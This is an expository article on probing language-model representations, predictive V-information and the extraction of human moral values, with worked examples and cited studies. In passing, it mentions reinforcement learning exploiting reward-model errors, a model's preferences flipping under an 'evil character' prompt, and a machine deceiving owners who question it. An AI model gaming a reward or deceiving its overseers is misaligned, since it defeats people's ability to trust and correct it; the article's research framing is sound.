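# Usable Information in AI Models and the Extraction of Human Values

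## Representations, probes and bits

Value extraction is the attempt to take an AI model trained on large amounts of human writing and obtain from it a usable standard of what people judge good or bad. Novels, court reports, advice columns and forum arguments are full of moral judgements, so a model that predicts such text well has probably learned a good deal about them. The reader that extracts this information may be a person, a program, a second model or a small predictor. Every reader has limited time, data and computing power, so it may not be able to extract all of it. Usable information is the part that a reader with stated limits can obtain.

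### What a language model computes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position t, it computes P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the probability of every possible next token given the tokens before it. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, to raise the log-probability of the tokens that actually came next. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) gives the standard form of this objective. The objective doesn't refer to morality, so any information about human values that a pretrained model encodes is there because it helped with prediction.

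Strictly speaking, a pretrained model is a network at the end of this stage, before any training for a particular use. Chat assistants go through further training on instructions and human preferences. Many experiments on values use assistants, so their results do not show what pretraining alone contributed.

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text in a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the computation as a running sum. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length d. Each layer then adds the outputs of two modules to the vector at each position. An attention module brings in information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network transforms the vector at that position alone. The vector after layer ℓ is therefore the starting vector h₀ plus everything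 layers 1 to ℓ have added. A last step converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token.

A representation is the intermediate vector of activations that a model computes for an input at a given layer. In current models it usually has thousands of entries. Few of them mean anything on their own, since a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. A person can learn almost nothing by looking at the raw numbers, so interpreting them requires a tool.

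### Probes

A probe is a small predictor that researchers train to recover some property of the input from a representation. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, describes the procedure. The researcher takes a model already trained on one dataset and runs it on a second, in which every input is labeled for the property of interest. The researcher records the representation at a chosen layer and trains the probe to predict the labels from the recorded vectors. The original model is frozen, so only the probe's parameters change. The researcher then tests the probe on examples held out from its training.

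The simplest probe is the linear probe, softmax(Ah + b). It multiplies the representation h by a matrix A, adds a vector b, and uses the softmax function to turn the resulting scores into positive probabilities that sum to one. For a yes-or-no property, this draws a flat boundary through the space of representations. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) probe adds a hidden layer, softmax(W₂ g(W₁h)), where g sets negative numbers to zero. This lets the probe draw curved and broken boundaries and combine features in ways that no linear probe can.

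Linear and MLP probes differ greatly in size. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) trained both to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For a representation of 1,000 numbers, a linear probe on this task needs about 45,000 weights. An MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units, the paper's default, needs more than a million. Both reached about 97% accuracy on ELMo, an early pretrained language model.

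### Measuring information in bits

Unlike accuracy, which only counts right answers, log loss takes a predictor's confidence into account. If a predictor gives probability q to the correct answer, its loss on that example is −log₂ q bits. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, a forecaster who always says "90% heads" loses 0.15 bits when the coin lands heads and 3.32 bits when it lands tails.

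Two probes with the same accuracy can have very different log losses. Suppose both are right on 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions. If one always assigns 90% probability to its answer, its average loss is 0.47 bits. If the other always assigns 99.9%, its average loss is 1.00 bits, about the same as assigning 50% to each answer on every question.

Log loss also suits moral questions on which people disagree. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) scores models by cross-entropy, which is the average of a model's log loss on each answer, weighted by the share of people who chose it. Suppose 70% of respondents pick one of two options. A model that assigns that option a probability of 70% scores 0.88 bits, the lowest possible. A model that assigns it 99% also favors the majority view but scores 2.00 bits, because it leaves only 1% for the answer that 30% of people chose.

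Entropy is the lowest average log loss a forecaster can reach without further information. For a variable Y, it equals H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), summed over the possible values of Y. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits, which is the average loss of a forecaster who always predicts heads with 90% probability.

Mutual information is how much knowing one variable, X, lowers the entropy of another, Y: I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y|X) is the average entropy left in Y once X is known. For example, if half the stories in a collection are labeled "wrong" and half "not wrong", the label has 1 bit of entropy. If a detector agrees with the label 90% of the time in both halves, 0.47 bits remain once its output is known, so the output carries 0.53 bits of information about the label. The definition assumes that whoever predicts Y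 makes the best possible use of X, however much data or computation that takes.

According to the data processing inequality, processing cannot add information. If Z depends on X alone (possibly with some randomness) and has no other connection to Y, then I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). For example, if the detector's reports pass through a faulty line that reverses one in ten, the received reports agree with the label only 82% of the time and carry 0.32 bits instead of 0.53. A neural network's representation is computed from the input text, so it cannot carry more bits about a label than the text does.

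Training a probe can be interpreted as estimating the mutual information between a representation and a property, a view Belinkov traces through several earlier works. The estimate is a lower bound, because no predictor can have an average loss below H(Y|X). If a probe's loss averages 0.6 bits on fresh examples of a balanced yes-or-no label, the representation must carry at least 0.4 bits about that label. It may carry far more in a form that this probe could not use.

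### Three meanings of "extracting values"

Researchers use similar language for three rather different achievements, and success at one of them is no guarantee of success at the others.

Predicting human moral judgements is the most modest of these. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, compared 75 model configurations with the results of the Moral Machine experiment, which had collected 40 million human decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Takemoto estimated how strongly nine factors, including age, species and the number of lives at stake, influenced the choices of people and of each model, and then measured the distance between the human and model estimates. The distance shrank slowly as models grew, by about 21% for each tenfold increase in parameters. Model size accounted for half of the variation.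 Takemoto mostly tested models with instruction training, because purely pretrained ones often respond unreliably to conversational prompts, so the study leaves open how much of the same information a purely pretrained model contains.

A more demanding aim is to obtain a reward function, which scores each possible output so that reinforcement learning can train a model to produce higher-scoring ones. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) built one from probes in *Features as Rewards*. It rewarded factual accuracy rather than moral value, but the method shows what the aim involves. They used a larger model with web search to label claims made by a chat model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, as supported or false. They then trained probes on a frozen copy of Gemma to predict those labels and to judge attempted repairs. The model under training had to maintain, retract or correct each claim that the probes flagged,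 and the probes' scores served as the reward. Hallucinations fell by 58% when the best of 32 sampled repairs was chosen each time. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the trained model making fewer false claims initially; the rest depended on running the probes and repairs alongside it. Scoring a repair with the probes cost about a ninetieth as much as scoring it with the larger model.

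Errors on rare inputs matter more for a reward than for a predictor. Reinforcement learning moves the model being trained towards whatever scores well, including outputs that score well by mistake, so an error that was rare in the test data can become common. Prasad and colleagues point to the same danger in highly expressive reward models, because many different scoring rules fit a limited set of labels and the one that training happens to find may fail on other inputs. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) go beyond building a reward from labels and argue that any model trained on next-token prediction already contains a general reward function, equivalent to one inferred from recorded behaviour.

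Probes can also be used to change what the model itself does. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, offered the chat model Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks and recorded which one it carried out. From these choices they calculated a utility for each task, a number that is higher the more reliably the model picks it, and trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the model's activations. They then added the probe's weight vector to the activations on one task's tokens and subtracted it on the other's. Varying the sign and strength of this change moved the chance that the model chose the task with the added vector from about 1% to about 99%. A random vector of the same size had no effect. This control over the model's choices involved no information about human morality.

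### Knowledge of human values and the model's own preferences

The last experiment shows the difference between a model's knowledge of human values and its own preferences, which the phrase "the model's values" tends to obscure. The knowledge is the information in the model that helps to predict what people judge right or wrong, while the preferences are regularities in what the model chooses. A language model can encode a moral code that plays little part in its choices, just as a historian may know in detail what medieval monks held sacred without sharing any of their beliefs.

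*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separates models' judgments of what is right from their predictions of what people do by changing the wording of the question. Its prompts describe someone who witnesses a crime, and vary the severity of the crime and the witness's closeness to the offender. Six models then answered one of three questions: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and "Do you report it in that situation?" Every model favoured reporting when asked what is right, with median rates above 90%. The models gave much lower rates when asked what people do, and these rates fell as the offender became a friend or a relative. Their answers about themselves stayed close to their answers about what is right. A researcher who wanted "the model's view of human values" could therefore get two quite different results from the same scenario.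 The self-reports need some caution because the crimes were hypothetical.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found a comparable gap using 3,000 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. When the instructions named a value, such as security or benevolence, and asked for the action that best fitted it, four models picked the intended action 88.7% of the time on average, which is good evidence that they know which actions fit which values. But the values models endorsed on a standard questionnaire correlated only weakly, at 0.32, with the values behind the actions they chose when no value was named. The correlation for people was only slightly higher, at 0.41, so part of the gap may come from the questionnaire.

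A model's preferences can also shift while its parameters stay the same. Gilg and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, each followed by a compliant response. Under the default assistant, their probe scored the harmful versions 4.52 points lower on average. After a prompt told the model to play an evil character, the probe scored them 1.15 points higher. The probe was tracking what the active character favours. If someone had used the same direction to measure human values, the prompt would have reversed their result.

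### The model or the probe

Suppose a researcher collects a few thousand short stories with human verdicts, trains a probe on a model's representations of them, and finds that it correctly predicts the verdicts on new stories 90% of the time. This result alone doesn't establish that the model represents right and wrong, because the probe was itself trained on human verdicts and may have learned much of the distinction from them.

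Hewitt and Liang point out that if a representation preserves everything about the input, a probe with enough expressive power and training data can learn any task from it. In their part-of-speech example, a probe might detect a consistent difference between the representations of nouns and verbs, or it might identify each word from its vector and memorize the word's usual label. Both methods give high accuracy, but only the first reflects grammar that the model has learned. The same problem arises with moral verdicts. Stories with the verdict "wrong" contain more words like "stole" and "lied", and a probe that learns a list of such words from the human labels will predict many verdicts correctly, even if the model does nothing with those words beyond passing them along.

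Comparisons with untrained networks show that the worry arises in practice. Belinkov reviews studies in which researchers replaced the original model with a randomized version that had learned nothing, and probes could still decode a significant amount of information from its activations.

Barez and colleagues note that low probe accuracy may mean that the information is absent or that the probe was too weak to find it. Some researchers favour linear probes because they have little capacity to learn a task themselves. Others prefer MLPs because a model may store a useful property in a form that a linear probe cannot read. A restricted probe may therefore miss values that the model does encode, while a powerful one may learn them from the labels, leading researchers to attribute them to the model by mistake.

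## Why a reader without limits finds everything in every model

One way out of this dilemma is to put no restriction on the probe and measure how many bits the best possible reader could get from a representation. This quantity is the mutual information, but for most representations it is the same whether or not the network has learned anything.

### The argument from input preservation

Let S be a text, R = f(S) the representation that a model computes from it, and T a property of interest, such as a panel's verdict on the story in the text. The argument has three premises:

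1. The model computes R from S alone.
2. Different texts have different representations, so some function g recovers the text: g(R) = S.
3. The reader can apply any function to R, including g, at no cost.

Computing R from S cannot add information about T, by the data processing inequality, so I(T;R) ≤ I(T;S). Recovering S from R cannot add any either, so I(T;S) ≤ I(T;R). The two are therefore equal, and the representation carries exactly as much information about the verdict as the raw text. If the text fixes the verdict completely, both equal H(T), the verdict's entropy, which is 1 bit when the panel gives the verdict "wrong" for half the stories.

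Even an untrained network with random weights carries the full bit, as long as it gives each story a different vector. So does a catalogue that gives each story a serial number. A person who sees the number 48,213 learns nothing about right and wrong, but mutual information assumes a reader who knows the true probability of each verdict given each representation. Such a reader already knows the panel's verdict on every story and needs the representation only to identify the story, so the calculation counts the reader's moral knowledge as information in the model. Bayesian mutual information replaces the true probabilities with the beliefs of a particular reader.

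### Pimentel and colleagues' derivation

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reached this result while defending powerful probes. Let q(t|r) be the probability that a probe assigns to label t given representation r, and p(t|r) the true probability. The probe's average log loss splits into two parts:

H_q(T|R) = H(T|R) + E[KL(p‖q)]

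The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the probe's average extra loss, in bits, from using q in place of p. A smaller divergence brings the probe's lower bound on the mutual information closer to the true value, so the best probe is the one with the lowest loss, however complex it is. Pimentel and colleagues therefore call Hewitt and Liang's distinction between finding structure and learning the task a "false dichotomy".

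They then applied the input-preservation argument to BERT, an early pretrained language model. If BERT gives every word in every sentence a unique vector, its vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. They accepted that, under their own definition, looking for syntax in BERT's representations is "nonsensical", since anyone can work out the answer in advance.

To make the measurements informative, they introduced control functions. A control function c deliberately discards part of the representation, and the gain is the information lost with it:

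G = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R)

The control functions replace each vector with a fixed vector for its word, which removes the influence of the sentence. The gain is then meant to show how much BERT's use of context adds. With a perfect probe, however, the gain equals I(T;S|W), the information that a sentence S adds about a word's label T once the reader knows the word W. This is a property of the language, so it is the same for any model that preserves its input.

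Real probes gave a different picture. The authors tested a multilingual BERT on parts of speech in eleven languages, training 50 deep MLP probes for each estimate and keeping the best. One comparison used fastText, which assigns each word a single vector regardless of context. These are the results for four of the languages, in bits:

| Language | Entropy of the label | Loss with BERT | Loss with fastText | Estimated gain |
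|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Finnish | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |

The estimated gain was zero or negative in six of the eleven languages, although a true gain cannot be negative. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to finite training data, which kept the probes from learning to extract information that BERT's vectors must contain. BERT did better than fastText in every language at labeling the grammatical relation between two words, a task that depends more on context, but by at most 12% of the label's entropy.

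Even the strongest probes the authors could train were limited readers, and the probes' losses measured how easily they could use each kind of vector. The authors recommend that future work define this "ease of extraction" rigorously. They note that counting a probe's layers would not be enough, because an MLP with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it has enough hidden units.

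### When a representation preserves its input

The premise most open to doubt is that different texts have different representations. Pimentel and colleagues support it with a counting argument. Sentences can be listed one by one, but there are too many real-valued vectors to list, so the probability that any two sentences share a vector would be zero if the vectors were drawn at random from a continuous distribution. Trained networks do not draw their vectors at random, though. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues directly that language models never map two different prompts of limited length to the same hidden state. An earlier proof covered only transformers with random weights.

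Rounding makes the premise false in principle. A vector of 1,000 numbers stored at 16 bits each has at most 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible values. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can form more strings of 1,100 tokens than that, so some strings must share a vector. Nearly all strings of that length are gibberish, however, and the count gives no reason to expect that two texts anyone would write share a vector.

Pooling, which combines the vectors of a whole text into one, can lose more information. If each word has a fixed vector, "Ann robbed Ben" and "Ben robbed Ann" have the same average, so no reader can tell from it who did wrong. Averaging a transformer's vectors need not have this effect, because each vector already depends on the words around it. In a model that reads from left to right, the vector at the third word carries no information about how the story ends, unless the opening reveals it. A layer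 with very few possible outputs loses the most. For example, a single yes-or-no output can carry at most 1 bit of information about anything.

When information about the text is lost, the loss of information about T has a ceiling:

I(T;S) − I(T;R) ≤ H(S|R)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the text that remains once the reader has the representation. If it averages 0.05 bits, the representation still carries at least 0.95 bits of a 1-bit verdict. Mutual information can therefore show that a representation has discarded something essential, such as who robbed whom, but it cannot distinguish two representations that both keep nearly everything, even if one comes from a network that has learned about morality and the other from a network with random weights.

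### Rocks, waterfalls and chess

Philosophers of mind had already debated a similar argument about computation. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine defined by its states and the rules for which state follows which. If he were right, and running the right program were enough for having a mind, a rock would have a mind. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the construction. A rock's exact physical state never repeats, so its history from 12:00 to 12:07 divides into seven distinct one-minute stages. If we call the odd stages A and the even stages B, the rock goes through ABABABA, as a machine that alternates between states A and B would. The same relabeling works for any machine that takes no input.

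Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, discusses a version with a waterfall. Physical law takes each of n possible starting states sᵢ to a different final state tᵢ. Choose any rearrangement σ of the numbers 1 to n, label each starting state i and label its final state σ(i). Under these labels the waterfall computes σ, which might encode a program for playing chess. The labels have the same role here as the decoding function of an unlimited reader. Whoever writes them must already know the chess moves, just as the reader of the serial numbers must already know the verdicts. (Causal analysis of neural networks faces a parallel theorem about unrestricted alignment maps.)

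Chalmers objects that Putnam's rock matches only a single run of the machine. To implement a machine, a system must also behave correctly in circumstances that did not arise, so that if it had been in the state labeled C, it would have moved to the state labeled D. Putnam's labels don't guarantee this, and a slight change in the rock's surroundings could have sent it into a state with no label.

But Chalmers then shows that this requirement is easy to satisfy for machines without inputs. The object needs only one part that reliably passes through a sequence of states (a clock) and another that stays wherever someone sets it (a dial). Each dial setting starts a separate sequence of clock states, so the object has enough reliable transitions to match every rule of the machine. Chalmers therefore ties implementation to a different class of automata, and implementing one of these places "a very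 strong constraint on the system". *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) resists the appeal to unrealized circumstances and defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a finite period every open physical system implements the trace of a machine's run, which is the sequence of states the machine passes through.

For representations, the counterfactual requirement rules out a probe that has merely memorized the labels of its training examples. It does not rule out the unlimited reader, because that reader recovers the text from the representation and gives it the correct verdict, which works equally well for stories nobody has written yet.

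### Aaronson's reply

Aaronson asks what would happen if someone tried to use the waterfall to play chess. The player would need an efficient procedure for turning a chess position into a starting state of the water, and another for reading a good move from the final state. Aaronson conjectures that any such procedures would in effect solve the chess problem themselves. More precisely, for every chess program that uses the waterfall, there is an equally good program that doesn't use it and needs similar time and memory. This is unproven, but a chess program that needed substantially less time or memory with the waterfall's help would count against it.

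Complexity theorists faced the same difficulty in their own definitions. They call a problem complete for a class if an algorithm with free access to an oracle, which supplies solutions to that problem, can solve every other problem in the class. The class P contains the problems solvable in time that grows as a polynomial in the size of the input. If the algorithm may itself use polynomial time, every problem in P counts as complete, because the algorithm can ignore the oracle and solve the other problems itself. One standard remedy limits the algorithm's working memory to an amount proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. Aaronson concludes that calling two computations equivalent is meaningful only if the translation between them uses methods too weak to solve either problem. A probe with enough data and capacity to learn the panel's verdicts from scratch fails this condition.

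One might object that Aaronson's reply presupposes a user. The original dispute was about whether the waterfall computes anything in its own right, and it seems odd for the answer to depend on whether it would help a chess player. Aaronson considers the criterion observer-independent because it refers to all possible programs, not to what any person wants. He accepts that it requires a choice of encoding, since a description of the waterfall's states could have the chess solutions written into it, but replies that every computational problem involves such a choice. Factoring, for example, would be trivial if people wrote whole numbers as lists of their prime factors. The objection has some force if the question is whether a waterfall has a mind, but much less in value extraction, where somebody wants to use the model and can specify the form of the stories it receives and the verdicts it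 gives.

### Information and knowledge

In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Alex Flint looked for a physical definition of knowledge that could be used to tell, for example, whether a robot vacuum cleaner had learned human psychology. The definition had to apply to the machine's internal state because the machine might deceive owners who questioned it.

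Mutual information is almost everywhere, so it can't define knowledge. Light reflected from the Earth leaves subatomic traces on a rock in orbit, so the rock acquires an enormous amount of information about human affairs. Flint requires knowledge to be both informative and ready for use in action, and the traces on the rock are informative but not ready for use.

In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), Flint tried to define knowledge by its effect on behaviour. A self-driving go-kart that models the track and plans for a right turn will perform badly if someone swaps in a left turn at the last moment. A go-kart that drives straight until it hits a wall will perform no worse than usual, even if it carries a recorder that stores more information about the track than the first kart has. The swap therefore distinguishes a model that guides action from data that is only stored.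 The definition fails for a ship that draws an accurate map of a coastline and sinks before anyone uses it, because the map seems to contain knowledge although it never affected any action. Flint ends the post without a satisfactory definition.

The replies showed the same disagreement that researchers have over probes. A commenter on Flint's first post, duck_master, defended mutual information, arguing that anyone who examined the rock in enough detail for long enough really could learn about human affairs from it. Another, TAG, asked how knowledge could then ever be absent. In a later comment, duck_master distinguished knowledge from actionable knowledge, which needs a sufficiently simple representation, and gave the example of a computer that stores only cryptographic hashes of what it observes. A hash is easy to compute from a file but infeasible to reverse, so nobody could act on those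 records. Flint doubted that simplicity was enough, since notches on a piece of wood that record the moon's path are simpler than a textbook on Newtonian mechanics but far less useful.

Other commenters focused on the reader. Chris_Leong suggested measuring the complexity of the decoder needed to extract the facts. Charlie Steiner, replying to Flint's go-kart post, argued that the ship's map counts as knowledge because people expect maps to be legible to someone nearby, which the arrangement of its atoms alone cannot establish. Chloe Thompson proposed the formula K(x) − K(x|r), where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces the fact x, and K(x|r) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given the object r. Thompson soon withdrew it as a measure of usability. The formula accounts for a program's length but not its running time, and its average value is close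 to ordinary mutual information.

### Comparing costs with and without the model

Aaronson's criterion applies to pretrained models as well as waterfalls. For a given family of questions, target accuracy and measure of resources, let C₀ be the least a reader needs to reach the target from the raw text alone, and C_M the least a reader needs with access to the model as well. The model's contribution is C₀ − C_M. If a reader needs 50,000 labeled stories to predict the panel's verdicts from the text but only 500 with the model's representations, the model has replaced 49,500 labels. A catalogue of serial numbers would replace none. For a reader without limits, both amounts are zero, so the difference is zero for every model.

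The family of questions matters because a single question can be hard or easy depending on how the reader approaches it. Aaronson's example is whether 432,150 is composite, meaning divisible by some smaller number other than 1. People find this hard to decide for large numbers in general, but easy for those that end in 0. Similarly, a reader may need only a list of words to identify the wrongdoers in a set of stories where every wrongdoer "stole" or "lied", and a model that encodes a great deal about morality would then save the reader almost no work.

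The result can also flip depending on whether we limit the reader's running time or its length in bits. A table of every possible story with its verdict takes little time to consult but an astronomical number of bits to write down. A program that reverses a hash by trying every possible input is only a few lines long but would take far too long to finish.

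## Usable information: what a limited reader can extract

Comparing how hard information is to decode requires an exact statement of what the reader can do. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define this as the set of predictors the reader may use, which they call V. They then calculate information as for mutual information, subtracting the loss with side information from the loss without it, but allow only predictors in V. The result is still in bits, but it can differ between a trained network and a catalogue of serial numbers even when the mutual information is the same for both.

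### Predictive V-information

Let X be the side information, such as a representation, and Y the variable to predict, such as a panel's verdict. A predictor f takes either a value x or a null input, written ∅, which stands for having no side information. It returns a probability distribution over Y, and f[x](y) is the probability it gives to y after receiving x. Xu and colleagues then define three quantities:

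H_V(Y|∅) = inf E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)], over all f in V

H_V(Y|X) = inf E[−log₂ f[X](Y)], over all f in V

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

The infimum (inf) is the lowest value that the predictors in V can reach or come arbitrarily close to. The V-entropy H_V(Y|∅) is therefore the best average log loss without side information, and the conditional V-entropy H_V(Y|X) is the best with it. Their difference is the predictive V-information, or usable information. Balanced verdicts have a V-entropy of 1 bit, so if the best linear probe has an average log loss of 0.6 bits, a linear reader can use exactly 0.4 bits. For mutual information, the same 0.4 bits was only a lower bound.

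V must also satisfy a condition called optional ignorance, which makes it a "predictive family". If any predictor in V outputs a distribution P for some input, V must contain a predictor that outputs P for every input, including ∅. The reader can then always ignore the side information. Linear probes meet the condition because setting their weights to zero leaves a constant prediction.

Optional ignorance guarantees that V-information is never negative, because a reader given X can still ignore it and make the best constant prediction. V-information is zero whenever X and Y are independent.

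If V contains every possible function, so that the reader has no limits, V-information equals mutual information. Such a family includes the true probabilities, so the Kullback–Leibler term in the loss falls to zero and only H(Y|X) remains. The same reasoning gives H(Y) for the null input, and the difference H(Y) − H(Y|X) is the mutual information.

Enlarging the family never raises either entropy, a property called monotonicity, but it can raise or lower the difference between them. Suppose the verdicts are balanced, X reveals each one exactly, and V contains only predictors that give "wrong" a probability of 1% or 99%. With X, the best loss is 0.015 bits. Without X, the reader must still give one verdict a probability of 99%, so the average loss is 3.3 bits. The V-information is therefore about 3.3 bits, although the verdict has only 1 bit of entropy. Adding predictors that give "wrong"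 a probability of 50% lowers the V-information to 0.985 bits. If the family can match the overall frequency of each label, as linear and MLP probes can, V-information never exceeds mutual information, and enlarging the family never lowers it.

V-information also depends on direction, unlike mutual information. Any computer can multiply two large primes quickly, but nobody knows a fast way to recover them from their product on an ordinary computer. Cryptographers conjecture that some functions h are one-way, meaning that a polynomial-time program can compute h(x) from x but none can recover x from h(x). Xu and colleagues note that for such a function, I_V(X→h(X)) is far greater than I_V(h(X)→X) if V contains all polynomial-time predictors.

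### A worked example with two bits

In a set of stories about a doctor and a patient, let a be 1 if the patient asked for treatment and b be 1 if the doctor gave it, and suppose that a and b are independent fair coin flips. The label Y is 1 if the doctor went against the patient's wishes. This happens when exactly one of the two bits is 1, so Y = a XOR b. The label has 1 bit of entropy, and a and b together determine it, so together they carry 1 bit of mutual information about it.

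A logistic reader computes a score s = w₀ + w₁a + w₂b and gives Y = 1 the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Let ℓ(z) = log₂(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The reader's loss is ℓ(s) when the label is 1 and ℓ(−s) when it is 0:

| a | b | Label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | ℓ(−w₀) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | ℓ(w₀ + w₂) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | ℓ(w₀ + w₁) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | ℓ(−w₀ − w₁ − w₂) |

The four arguments of ℓ sum to zero for any weights, so their average is zero. Because ℓ is convex, the average of its four values is at least ℓ(0) = log₂ 2 = 1 bit. No choice of weights can therefore bring the average loss below 1 bit, which is the reader's loss with no side information. The V-information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

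The reader now gets a third input, the product ab, with its own weight w₃. Since a XOR b = a + b − 2ab, the weights w₀ = −k, w₁ = w₂ = 2k and w₃ = −4k produce a score of k when the label is 1 and −k when it is 0. The loss is log₂(1 + e⁻ᵏ) in all four cases, which is 0.01 bits at k = 5 and approaches zero as k grows, so the V-information is now 1 bit. The mutual information was 1 bit throughout, because ab can be computed from a and b.

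With two hidden units, an MLP reader can compute a XOR b without the product, as g(a + b) − 2g(a + b − 1), where g sets negative numbers to zero. The same pair of bits therefore contains 0 usable bits about a XOR b for a linear reader and 1 for an MLP reader.

### How computation creates usable information

Xu and colleagues give an example from cryptography. In RSA encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but only someone with the private key can feasibly decrypt it. Each message corresponds to one encrypted text, so the two have the same mutual information with any label Y, such as the message's topic. Let X be the encrypted text, t the decryption procedure and V a class of language-processing functions. Then I_V(t(X)→Y) > I_V(X→Y) ≈ 0, so decryption creates usable information.

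Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, disagree, because processing makes existing information more usable without adding new information. The disagreement is mostly about wording. The inequality is a theorem about mutual information and remains true, but the analogous inequality can fail for V-information. The doctor example proves this without the assumption about what codebreakers can do that the RSA example needs.

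Processing helps only when it includes a step that the reader can't take. If, for every predictor f in V, applying t and then f is also a predictor in V, the reader can reach from X any loss it can reach from t(X), so t adds no usable information. A logistic reader gains a full bit from the product ab because it can't multiply its inputs, while an MLP gains nothing because it can compute the product itself. For the same reason, a pretrained model can make moral verdicts more usable to a linear probe by computing combinations of words that the probe can't. These combinations need not be learned, however. A network with random weights also combines its inputs nonlinearly, and with enough random combinations of a and b, a logistic reader could recover the label too.

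### Estimating it from examples

To estimate V-information, a researcher trains one predictor with the input and another without it, then subtracts their losses on fresh examples. A trained predictor's expected loss has three parts:

loss = H(Y|X) + [H_V(Y|X) − H(Y|X)] + [loss − H_V(Y|X)]

The uncertainty H(Y|X) remains for every reader. The first bracket is the loss added by restricting the reader to V, which *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) calls the V-entropy gap. The second bracket is the loss added by not finding the best predictor in V. According to *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation* (2026), a more informative representation reduces H(Y|X), a richer family reduces the first bracket, and better training and calibration reduce the second. In the doctor example, the logistic reader's whole loss comes from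 the restriction, so more training would not reduce it.

V-information does not account for training failure. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) constructs two systems with the same 1 bit of V-information, one of which classifies every case correctly while the other is wrong half the time. A high value shows that the family contains a good reader, but the reader in use may be much worse.

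Xu and colleagues also bound the error from using a finite sample. Suppose that log f[x](y) always lies between −B and B. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the V-information computed on N examples differs from the true value by at most

4R_N + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

The Rademacher complexity R_N measures how closely predictions from the family can match random plus and minus signs on N examples. It is larger for more flexible families and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The guarantee is quite loose. With B = 5 bits, 10,000 examples and 90% confidence, the second term alone is 0.24 bits, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many examples. Still, estimators of mutual information have worse problems in high dimensions. Estimates from one popular method cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, so with batches of 1,024 examples they are capped at 10 bits, whatever the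 true value.

### What a representation adds to a baseline

Researchers have usually measured what a representation R adds to a baseline B, such as the words themselves, by training one probe on each and subtracting the scores, which estimates I_V(R→Y) − I_V(B→Y). *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) points out that this difference can be negative even when R contains information that B lacks. For example, a representation that encodes part of speech only for ambiguous words will score below the words alone, because most words are unambiguous.

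They propose conditional V-information instead:

I_V(R→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,R)

One probe receives the baseline followed by a vector of zeros, and the other receives the baseline followed by the representation. The representation then loses nothing for lacking what the baseline already supplies. Hewitt and colleagues applied linear probes to ELMo, whose two upper layers take context into account, and used its context-free word layer as the baseline. They obtained these results, in bits:

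| Property | Subtraction, layer 1 | Subtraction, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Measured by subtraction, layer 2 appears to have lost a fifth of the part-of-speech information that layer 1 adds. The conditional measure halves this gap, so much of the apparent loss was information that the word layer already held. In RoBERTa, a later model with twelve contextual layers, the part-of-speech information that context adds also lasted into much deeper layers than subtraction had indicated. Sentiment, the property closest to a value judgement, showed the same pattern under both methods.

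The new measure depends on the reader's limits. In the doctor example, b has one full bit of mutual information with the label once a is known, but a logistic reader that already has a gains 0 bits from b.

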